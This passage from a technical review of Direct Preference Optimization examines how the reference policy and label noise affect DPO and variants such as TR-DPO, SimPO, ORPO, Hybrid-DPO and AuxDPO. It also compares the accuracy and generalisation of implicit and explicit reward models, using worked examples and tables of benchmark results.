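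In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how a poor reference affects DPO. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and then trained it with DPO to write positive ones. For one version, they mixed text from the untuned GPT-2-large into the fine-tuning data but left the preference pairs unchanged. With β at 0.1, they report that rewards converged once the KL divergence from the reference passed 10 nats, and that the model with the cleaner reference significantly outperformed the other. The poorer text also gave DPO a worse starting model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the starting point. The two models' KL divergences are also measured from different references.

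A lower β helped when the reference was poor. When all the fine-tuning text was low-quality, a β of 0.01 did better than 0.1. On the Anthropic dialogue data, Wu and colleagues likewise found that the best β fell as they raised the share of rejected responses in the fine-tuning set. They explain this with an approximation in which the best β is √(V / 2η), where V is the variance of the reward under the reference and η is the KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing four times the divergence halves β. The explanation also assumes that a noisier reference calls for a larger η, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the formula.

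Liu and colleagues tried references stronger than the model they were training. One was mistral-v0.2, an instruction-tuned model from the same base as mistral-7b, and the other was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. For each combination, the table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score across several values of β.

| Trained model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | mistral-v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
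|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| tulu-2-7b | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The only clear gain came from training mistral-7b with mistral-v0.2 as its reference. Tulu-2-7b improved by less than a point with Llama 3 as its reference. With mistral-v0.2, it did worse than before training and produced degenerate text at every β of 0.1 or below. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the trained model, probably through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. The results fit that conclusion, but four combinations are too few to test it. A shared tokenizer doesn't seem necessary, since tulu-2-7b and Llama 3 use different ones. When the tokenizers differ, DPO can still compare whole responses, but its token-by-token interpretation no longer applies.

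Some of the gain may come from imitating the reference. The DPO optimum approaches the reference as β grows, and mistral-v0.2 scores 20.55 by itself, slightly more than the model trained with it as the reference. The best β with this reference was 1, compared with 0.01 when mistral-7b was its own reference. A larger β limits how far noisy labels can move the model, so a good reference lets a developer rely less on them. At a flip rate of 20%, even a unanimous preference can shift the relative log-probability of two responses by only 1.39 nats when β is 1, but by 139 nats when β is 0.01.

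### Updating the reference during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) proposed Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), which moves the reference towards the model as it trains. A hard update copies the trained model into the reference every τ steps. A soft update sets the reference's parameters after every step to α times the trained model's parameters plus 1 − α times their old values. The loss on a pair becomes −log σ(β(Δ + g_t)), where g_t is the current reference gap. After a hard update, the implicit reward measures only the change since the last copy.

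This removes the single penalised objective from which DPO is derived. Suppose that training reaches the optimum before each hard update. Every stage then multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β) and rescales it, so after K stages

π_K(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(K · r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum of one ordinary DPO run with β divided by K, so the penalty for leaving the original model disappears as the updates continue.

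These updates help when the original reference is wrong and the labels are right. In the running example, a reference with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 for A, B and C left C, the worst response, as the most probable at a β of 1. A second stage would make A the most probable, with probabilities of 0.59, 0.24 and 0.17. But the updates also remove the original reference's protection against biased labels. Suppose that the reference makes A 16 times as probable as C, while annotators favour C with log-odds of 0.5 because it is longer. At a β of 0.5, A is 5.9 times as probable as C after one stage and 2.2 times after two, but C becomes more probable than A after the third.

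Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to stop DPO from moving probability to responses outside the data. They point out that the loss flattens as the margin u grows. Its curvature in u is σ(u)σ(−u), which falls from 0.25 at u = 0 to 0.02 at u = 4. They suggest that this flattening makes it hard for training to recover once likelihood displacement has begun. Updating the reference returns the margin to zero and restores the curvature.

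Updating the reference policy also restores the size of the gradient, but it does not make the gradient favour raising the probability of the preferred response over lowering that of the rejected one. The evidence for the explanation comes mainly from a small artificial task, which Gorbatovski and colleagues ran with 100 random seeds. On this task, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences and raised that of the preferred ones.

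In tests on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia models of three sizes, hard updates every 512 steps won more comparisons with DPO than they lost in five of six cases, as judged by GPT-4. Soft updates with an α of 0.6 did so in three of six. With Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, hard updates scored 27.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2 for DPO, but Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO score from another paper instead of training DPO themselves. Yuan and colleagues trained both methods on four models, and TR-DPO scored between 1.4 and 7.5 points higher than DPO on each.

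Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the original model. At high divergence, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's responses higher, and lowering β in ordinary DPO didn't raise its ratings to the same level. Since the two approaches have the same ideal optimum, the advantage probably comes from the path training takes.

Soft updates with an α of 0.6 keep the reference only a step or so behind the trained model, so every implicit reward margin stays near zero and every pair keeps a gradient weight close to 0.5. If 80 of 100 similar labels favour concise answers, the net push towards concise answers is the same at every step, and their common margin no longer settles at the log-odds of 80%. Random flips at a rate of 20% cut this push by 40% without changing its direction. But if the network can tell the pairs apart, each wrong label also keeps pushing the model with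 the same strength until training stops.

### Removing the reference

The simplest reference-free loss sets g to zero, which leaves −log σ(βΔ). Its implicit reward is β log π_θ(y|x), so a response gets a high reward if the trained model is likely to produce it. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to maximising average reward plus β times the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy gives all responses equal probability. The loss is therefore equivalent to DPO with a uniform reference policy.

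A uniform reference policy is terrible for language because nearly all of the about 10²⁴⁹ possible 53-token texts are gibberish. If one good text had reward R and all the others had zero, R/β would have to be about 573 for the good text to get half the probability.

Liu and colleagues tuned β separately for this loss and for DPO, starting from mistral-7b. They also tested a loss whose reward is β times the log-probability of the prompt given the response. That loss is equivalent to DPO with a reference that assigns each response the probability it would have without the prompt.

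| Training | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Ranking accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.57 | 0.435 | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.605 | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 0.697 | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 0.602 | 389 |

DPO scored highest, although the model trained without a reference ranked more pairs correctly. That model wrote responses about twice as long as DPO's. Liu and colleagues traced this difference to the token that ends a response. The reference-free model gave that token more extreme probabilities, but they distinguished less clearly between preferred and rejected responses.

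They suggest that the reference-free loss needs a large β because higher entropy prevents degeneration. But the entropy objective can't describe the trained model, because at a β of 100 its optimum would be almost entirely gibberish unless reward differences were in the tens of thousands. A simpler explanation is that a large β makes training stop early on each pair. Once the model favors the labeled winner by 0.1 nats, the pair's gradient weight is below 0.0001, so only pairs that the model ranks contrary to their labels still affect it. This is a weakness under label noise, because a mislabeled pair that the model ranks correctly keeps nearly full weight until the ranking reverses.

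### SimPO and ORPO

Later reference-free methods add other restraints. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, |y|, and require the preferred response to lead by a target margin γ. The loss of Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

In SimPO, the implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, which is close to the quantity that guides text generation. "SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" recommends a β of 2 to 2.5 and a target reward margin γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

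Dividing a response's log-probability by its length keeps long responses from scoring low just because they are long. Suppose a 300-token response has an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, and a 4-token response has an average of −1. Their totals differ by 446 nats, but their averages differ by only 0.5. Without the division, the model has to inflate the probability of long responses to fit labels that favour them, and Meng and colleagues found that it then wrote longer, worse responses.

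SimPO gives up two parts of DPO's derivation. DPO's intractable constant cancels because it is the same for both responses, but dividing by length would make it differ when the responses have different lengths. The target margin, γ, also breaks the Bradley–Terry model. With equal rewards and a γ of 1, each response has a 27% chance of being preferred, so the two probabilities add up to 54% instead of 100%. Meng and colleagues compare γ to the home advantage in sports versions of the Bradley–Terry model, but a home advantage is assigned to one side before the match, whereas SimPO applies γ against whichever response won.

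The margin therefore no longer equals the observed log-odds. If everyone prefers one response and 20% of labels are flipped, DPO's margin settles at 1.39 with unlimited labels, while SimPO's settles at 2.15 when γ is 1. At a β of 2, SimPO's margin corresponds to a difference of 1.08 nats per token, or 215 nats between two responses of 200 tokens. DPO at a β of 0.1 would shift their relative log-probability by 13.9 nats. SimPO has no reference gap to overcome, so the majority of labels always determines its eventual ranking by average log-probability. Random flips below 50% don't change that ranking when labels are plentiful, but nothing in the loss counteracts a systematic bias.

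SimPO has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues still measured a low KL divergence from that point, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the ability of large models to learn without forgetting.

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) uses a supervised term instead. In the form that Meng and colleagues give, its loss is

−log p(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log[p(y_w|x) / (1 − p(y_w|x))] − log[p(y_l|x) / (1 − p(y_l|x))])

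Here p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. The implicit reward is the log-odds of p. ORPO drops the KL-penalised objective, but its first term discourages likelihood displacement by increasing the loss when the preferred response becomes less probable.

That term also teaches the model to imitate mislabelled responses. If 90% of people prefer the better of two equally long responses and 20% of labels are flipped, 26% of the labels favour the worse one. A model trained on the supervised term alone would produce the better and worse responses in a ratio of 74 to 26. This error is bounded, whereas a single wrong label in DPO can produce an unlimited margin, but it sets a minimum for how often the model gives the worse response.

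The evidence on performance favors SimPO more than ORPO. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback. It scored 15.1 on AlpacaEval 2 with DPO, 14.7 with ORPO and 21.5 with SimPO. Liu and colleagues also cite a score of 14.7 for ORPO, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Zephyr, which used DPO with a β of 0.1, scored 13.42, but Liu and colleagues got 16.25 by reducing β to 0.01, which put DPO ahead of ORPO. They didn't test SimPO. The 21.5 that Meng and colleagues report for SimPO in a similar setup is well above 16.25, but only about a point above the 20.25 that DPO reached with mistral-v0.2 as its reference.

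SimPO's lead over DPO depends partly on the benchmark. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four models. SimPO had the higher length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score on all four, but on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts, DPO scored higher with Llama 3 (32.7 to 31.5) and Gemma 2 (60.3 to 55.3).

### Ignoring the reference when it contradicts the label

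Hybrid-DPO, which Yuan and colleagues published in February 2026, uses the loss

−log σ(β(Δ + min(g, 0)))

This ignores the reference gap when the reference favours the rejected response and otherwise matches DPO's loss.

Hybrid-DPO aims to prevent premature satisfaction, the early fading of DPO's gradient. When the trained model assigns equal probability to the two responses in a pair, DPO gives that pair a weight of σ(−βg). At a β of 0.1, the weight is 0.27 for a gap g of 10 nats and 0.007 for a gap of 50, so training on the second pair almost stops before the model ranks it correctly. Hybrid-DPO keeps the weight above 0.5 until the ranking changes.

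Hybrid-DPO's loss no longer matches a KL penalty towards any single reference, because the label determines whether the reference counts. Suppose the reference favours one response by g nats. The loss includes this gap only when the label favours the same response. If many labels are split evenly between the two responses, DPO leaves the trained model's gap at g, as it should when the labels contain no information, but Hybrid-DPO cuts it to g/2. A two-thirds majority of labels for the other response is enough to reverse a gap of any size, at any β. When 20% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 78% for that response produces this majority.

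This would correct many large gaps caused by length, but it would also remove the protection that a good reference offers. In the earlier example, 80% of labels wrongly favour a garbled response over a fluent one. DPO at a β of 0.1 keeps the garbled response 46 nats behind, while Hybrid-DPO would put it 11 nats ahead, making it about 60,000 times as probable as the fluent one.

Yuan and colleagues tested Hybrid-DPO on the original labels of UltraFeedback. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores from their runs. The researchers made the "Base" models by fine-tuning only on UltraChat, and the "Instruct" models were the developers' released versions.

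| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Ordinary DPO came last on every model, even though the researchers chose its β from 0.01 and 0.1. This weakens the apparent support for a fixed reference in Liu and colleagues' comparison. But Hybrid-DPO's scores overstate the effect of its new loss, because these runs also used a reference already trained with SimPO and required an extra margin of 10 nats for the preferred response. On the two Llama models, Hybrid-DPO beat DPO by 8.9 points with these two additions and by 4.7 points without them, averaged over raw and length-corrected scores.

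### Tests with flipped labels

Few experiments have tested these alternatives with deliberately flipped labels. Gorbatovski and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues used the original labels in their main experiments. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) offers indirect evidence about supervised terms. It adds one to a preference loss and compares the result with DPO when 50% or 100% of the preference data contains judgement noise. With 100% noise, DPO scored zero on Arena-Hard and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the method with the supervised term still performed acceptably. However, that term used a separate set of clean responses. ORPO has no such set and imitates whichever response the noisy label favours.

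Correcting flipped labels doesn't require a reference policy. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each label is to be right and weights it accordingly. It applies the same correction to losses with a reference (DPO and IPO) and without one (SimPO and CPO), and reports AlpacaEval 2 gains of up to 7 points over the uncorrected versions.

In the most direct test, Sun and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPO after flipping 10% or 20% of the labels. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses to a prompt, as ranked by a reward model, so most flips probably reversed a clear preference.

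| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 16.8 |
| DPO, original labels | 22.5 | 20.2 | 17.1 | 19.9 |
| SimPO, original labels | 29.3 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 26.9 |
| SimPO, 10% flipped | 26.2 | 28.6 | 20.0 | 24.9 |
| SimPO, 20% flipped | 24.5 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 23.1 |

SimPO trained with 20% of labels flipped scored higher than DPO trained with none flipped. Sun and colleagues didn't train DPO on the flipped data, so the results don't show which method loses more to noise. SimPO kept 80% of its average gain over the untrained model at a flip rate of 10%, and 62% at 20%. These shares are close to 1 − 2ε, the factor by which random flips at rate ε reduce the labels' net effect when every label has the same weight. The match could be a coincidence, since the results cover only one model and each AlpacaEval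 2 score has a standard error of more than a point.

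## The implicit reward compared with a separate reward model

The subtitle of the DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". This is true of any language model in a weak sense, because the implicit reward assigns a number to every response. But developers also expect a reward model to be able to represent the preferences behind the labels and to rank responses that no annotator has seen. An explicit reward model can learn from the same pairs with the same loss, which allows a direct comparison.

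### Rewards that the policy can express

With β and the reference policy fixed, each policy defines one implicit reward. A network with d parameters can therefore express only a d-dimensional family of rewards. The number of possible responses is far larger than d, so most reward functions have no matching policy that the network can represent. This misspecification of the policy class can occur even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Cyclic preferences are a different problem, because no reward function can represent them.

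Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that when the policy class cannot express the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward it can express, which they call a projection. Closeness is measured by the same frequency-weighted KL divergence that determined the best-fitting rewards for flipped labels, but here the labels are clean and unlimited, and the mismatch comes from the policy class. If the policy class can express the true reward, DPO recovers it regardless of the pair counts. Otherwise, DPO fits some pairs less accurately in order to fit others better, and the counts determine which pairs get priority.

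Their example has one prompt and three responses, called Middle, Best and Worst here, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter w and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(w), exp(−w) and 1, respectively. The reference has w = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. A positive w ranks the responses Middle, Worst, Best, and a negative w reverses that order. No value of w produces the true order of Best, Middle, Worst.

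Suppose nearly all comparisons are between Middle and Worst. Their true rewards differ by 1 and the implicit reward margin between them is βw, so the loss is lowest when βw is close to 1. But a positive w also makes Best the least likely response. The table shows the results for β = 1.

| Policy | Middle | Best | Worst | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
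| DPO, nearly all pairs Middle against Worst | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF optimum for the same policy class | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO lowers the average reward below the reference policy's, even though the labels are clean and unlimited. The reference gives every response the same probability, so poor coverage can't be the cause here, though it was in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

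If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO favours Middle only when more than about 65% of comparisons are between Middle and Worst. Gopalan and colleagues describe the pairs as samples from the reference policy, but a uniform reference would produce all three pairs equally often. DPO would then put Best first, though it would still fall short of the RLHF optimum. The failure to put Best first is more relevant to public datasets, whose pairs come from many models and selection rules.

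With a smaller β, the unbalanced data harms DPO differently. At a β of 0.1, DPO almost always answers Middle and earns just under 2, only slightly worse than the reference, whereas RLHF would almost always answer Best and earn 3.

The RLHF result assumes a perfect reward model. RLHF then cannot lower the average reward, because the reference policy has no penalty and the optimum must score at least as well. A real reward model also has limited capacity, so fitting one is a projection too. If it had only the single parameter in this example, it would learn the same wrong reward as DPO. The advantage of a separate reward model is that it doesn't have to double as a policy, so it can represent the true order of the three responses even though the policy can't. RLHF can then find the best policy available for that reward. The reward model still needs some comparisons that include Best.

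### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. If u is the implicit reward margin, the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(u + δ_w − δ_l)

Unrestricted offsets could fit the labels by themselves and leave the policy untrained. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the outcome of RLHF. When β is large, the policy stays near the reference, and the RLHF solution depends on the reward only through the gradient of the average reward at the reference. Offsets leave this gradient unchanged if

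Σ π_ref(y|x) · δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) = 0

where the sum covers all responses and averages over prompts.

In the three-response example, this condition requires Middle and Best to have equal offsets. AuxDPO can then set βw to −0.5 and raise Middle and Best by 1.5 relative to Worst. Best then leads Middle by 1 and Middle leads Worst by 1, as in the true reward. Because every pair now fits, the pair counts no longer affect the solution. At a β of 1, Best gets a probability of 0.51 and the average reward is 2.20, below the RLHF optimum's 2.42 because the theory is accurate only for large β. At a β of 5, w is −0.10 for AuxDPO and −0.11 for the RLHF optimum.

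Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten answer options. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback or on other MMLU-Pro questions, where the correct answer was the preferred response and a wrong answer was the rejected one. The comparison included IPO and DPO-Positive, a variant that penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

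| Training data | Before | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO also improved ranking accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two sources of training data. IPO did better than AuxDPO for Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

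Misspecification should matter most when a model has few trainable parameters. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by freezing different parts of the networks, and report that AuxDPO had a marked advantage when only the last block or a small adapter was trainable. That fits their explanation, but the gains in the table were measured with all parameters trainable.

The theory also fits large models less well than small ones. A model with eight billion parameters has far more gradient components than a dataset has responses. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the strict condition with a penalty calculated on each batch, and it keeps the offsets nonzero to avoid this solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an effect that the theory doesn't describe.

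### Misspecification with noisy labels

Gopalan and colleagues assume clean labels throughout, so applying their result to noisy labels is an inference. Qu and colleagues show that noise makes DPO's target the observed log-odds instead of the true ones, so DPO would project a distorted target onto the rewards its policy can express.

Uniform random flips have little effect on the direction of the result. At the start of training every margin is zero, so a flip rate of ε multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 2ε and leaves its direction unchanged, whatever the network. In the one-parameter example, the initial direction is also the final one, so a flip rate of 20% would not change which data make DPO favour Middle. It would reduce the gain from balanced data, lowering the average reward from 2.17 to 2.09. With the unbalanced data, the average would rise slightly, from 1.85 to 1.87, because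 DPO would move less in the wrong direction.

One-sided errors are more harmful. Suppose 60% of comparisons are between Middle and Worst, and each of the other two pairs makes up 20%. With clean labels, DPO favours Best. If annotators wrongly reject Best in 10% of the comparisons it should have won, the observed labels still favour Best over Middle by 66% to 34% and over Worst by 79% to 21%. An unrestricted reward fitted to these labels would still rank Best first, but the one-parameter policy now favours Middle.

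AuxDPO would rank Best first again, because its offsets give the loss as much freedom as an unrestricted reward. But it would not remove the annotators' errors, so the fitted margin of Best over Middle would be about 0.54 instead of 1.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

Even if a policy can express the right reward, training on a limited set of pairs may not find it. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made an early comparison of how the two kinds of reward generalise. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward from each of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three preference datasets, then measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three models.

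| Training data | Source of labels | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic dialogues | People | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On data similar to the training data, the separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of experiments, so neither was consistently better. On the other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average across five settings, and at most 7 points lower.

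Lin and colleagues also ran two narrower tests, one that changed the prompts and one that changed the responses. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4 labelled the new pairs. The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model in both tests. Changes in the responses matter for any method that uses the reward to score a model's new responses, because those responses become less like the training data as the model improves.

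### Reliance on surface tokens

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause of this difference. An explicit reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model. The network summarises the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and a linear layer turns that list into a score. The implicit reward uses the same network but is calculated from token probabilities.

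Suppose that a prompt asks for agreement or disagreement, each possible answer is a single token, and the training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". If the hidden representations stay fixed, a DPO step raises the model's raw score for "Yes" and lowers its raw score for "No". The raw scores of "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so the ratio of their probabilities and the difference between their implicit rewards don't change either. An explicit reward model raises its score for "Sure" if the representation of "Sure" is closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No", and lowers it if the reverse is true. If the network represents words with similar meanings similarly, "Sure" now scores higher than "Nope".

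Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses and fixed representations. The implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of unseen tokens, however long training lasts. The explicit reward eventually ranks every pair correctly that the maximum-margin separator of the training representations ranks correctly.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. A training step that raises the implicit reward of a preferred response can lower that of a paraphrase if the two use different tokens that are likely in the same places. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They labeled four agreeing responses as preferred and four disagreeing ones as rejected, then trained both kinds of reward on four small language models. Both reached 100% accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit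 reward stayed at 100%, but the implicit reward fell to about 2%.

The difference was smaller in realistic tests. Razin and colleagues trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics solutions. They tested the UltraFeedback models on changed wording, using paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and on new subjects, using mathematics and code. They tested the RewardMATH models on mathematics problems written differently, and on general chat and code.

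| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward does better when the wording changes but not when the subject changes, which matches the proposed mechanism. Razin and colleagues didn't freeze the representations in these experiments, so the effect doesn't depend on the assumption that they are frozen.

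The size of the gap on familiar data is less certain. For models trained on UltraFeedback, it was nearly 11 points in this study but less than 2 in the earlier one. Lin and colleagues found that the number of epochs, the learning rate and β together changed the implicit reward's accuracy for Gemma-7B by only 2.4 points, so such training settings seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Razin and colleagues also tested three other explanations. One, suggested by some researchers, was that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must generate good responses as well as recognise them. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs,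 although the model never generated a correct one.

Their theory shows why this is possible. A model can give every correct response an implicit reward at least δ higher than any incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, a total probability of 10⁻²⁰ would rise to at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the model would still almost never produce a correct response.

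A second possible explanation was that the implicit reward also depends on representations of unfinished responses. Neither giving explicit reward models those representations nor removing the reference policy from the implicit reward explained the gap. The fixed reference therefore doesn't seem to cause the poorer generalisation, and replacing it would not remove the reliance on surface tokens.

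### Whether an explicit reward model smooths out label errors

In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization: Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications*, which covers work up to September 2025, Xiao, Wang and colleagues write that a separate reward model learns general preferences, "effectively smoothing out noisy labels", while DPO overfits to individual pairs. The survey cites other papers for this but reports no experiment of its own. A separate reward model's greater accuracy on new wording doesn't show that it tolerates wrong labels.

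The loss itself does not provide this smoothing. An explicit reward model minimises the same loss on the same labels, so with unlimited data its margins also converge to the observed log-odds. If annotators consistently overrate long answers, both the explicit and the implicit reward will be too high for those answers.

A separate reward network does not prevent overfitting either. In Razin and colleagues' theorem, both kinds of reward eventually match every training label, including any wrong ones, if a perfect fit is possible.

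An explicit reward model may still plausibly average out more errors, because its updates spread between responses with similar representations, while an implicit reward's updates spread mainly between responses that share tokens. Suppose that 25 pairs all contrast agreement with disagreement, with five pairs in each of five wordings, and that 20% of labels are wrong at random. The majority of labels will be wrong 0.04% of the time if a reward pools all 25, and 6% of the time if it pools only the five with the same wording. This calculation is an inference from the mechanism and assumes that errors are random. If annotators share a bias, a reward that generalises across wordings will spread the bias to responses that the implicit reward might not have affected.

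Limiting the reward model's capacity would strengthen the averaging. Razin and colleagues note that reward models can perform competitively even when developers train only the final layer. That layer might have 4,096 weights, too few to match 60,000 randomly assigned labels, so it would have to follow patterns shared by many pairs. Stopping training early and penalising large scores would help for similar reasons, although developers can also stop DPO early. Both approaches can use a loss that corrects for flipped labels, since Chowdhury and colleagues say theirs also works for training the reward model in RLHF.

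A practical advantage of a separate reward model, whatever its architecture, is that developers can test it on a small set of carefully checked labels, and discard or retrain it, before they use it to change the language model. They can also average several reward models, which Lin and colleagues list among the established ways to improve reliability on unfamiliar data. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models, but not errors that they all learned from the same labels.

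*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) provides some direct evidence on explicit reward models. It trains Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a preference dataset with graded labels, after replacing varying shares of the labels with random ones. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response, accuracy was 80.4% when 25% of the labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were. With binary preference labels, these conditions would correspond to flip rates of 12.5%, 25% and 50%.

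This is a slow decline, but the experiments don't include an implicit reward for comparison. Accuracy also understates the damage, because random labels shrink margins long before they reverse them. An implicit reward's accuracy might therefore have declined just as slowly. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO is highly sensitive to flip rates of 10% to 30%, but it tests no separate reward model and evaluates the trained model's responses instead of the reward's accuracy.

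Lin and colleagues' datasets allow a rough, indirect check of whether explicit reward models average out label errors better than the implicit reward does. If they do, their advantage on familiar data should be largest where labels are noisiest. Human labels are probably less consistent than GPT-4's, yet the implicit reward was slightly ahead on both human-labelled datasets and behind on the one that GPT-4 labelled. This is weak evidence, because the datasets differ in many other ways and the test labels also contain errors. On unfamiliar data, however, the explicit reward's largest lead came after training on human labels, from the Anthropic dialogues.

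Researchers would need to train both kinds of reward from the same model on the same flipped labels, then test them on clean pairs with both familiar and new wording, to settle the matter. None of these studies does so. The claim that explicit reward models smooth out label errors is a reasonable hypothesis about random noise, but it has little support so far and doesn't clearly apply to systematic bias.

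### The case for the implicit reward

The implicit reward has done as well as an explicit one in several settings. Lin and colleagues found the two about equally accurate on familiar data, and Razin and colleagues found the same on familiar mathematics problems. On Hamiltonian cycles, the implicit reward scored slightly higher, at 99.3% to 98.0%. Its largest lead, nearly 10 points, came when models trained on UltraFeedback judged mathematics and code.

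That last advantage may not be reliable. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench, whose reasoning section also consists of mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% on that section and the explicit reward 83.0%, the reverse of the later result. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored higher both on that section (73.6% to 62.0%) and on the whole benchmark. Razin and colleagues tested more models, but they leave open why an implicit reward sometimes generalises better to a new subject.

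Explicit reward models did better on a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO scored 55.4 on average, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models had different training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using an implicit reward.

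Accuracy also matters less if a developer never uses the implicit reward to score anything, because ordinary DPO produces a policy for use. Reward accuracy becomes important in iterative DPO, where a reward labels the model's own new responses for further training.

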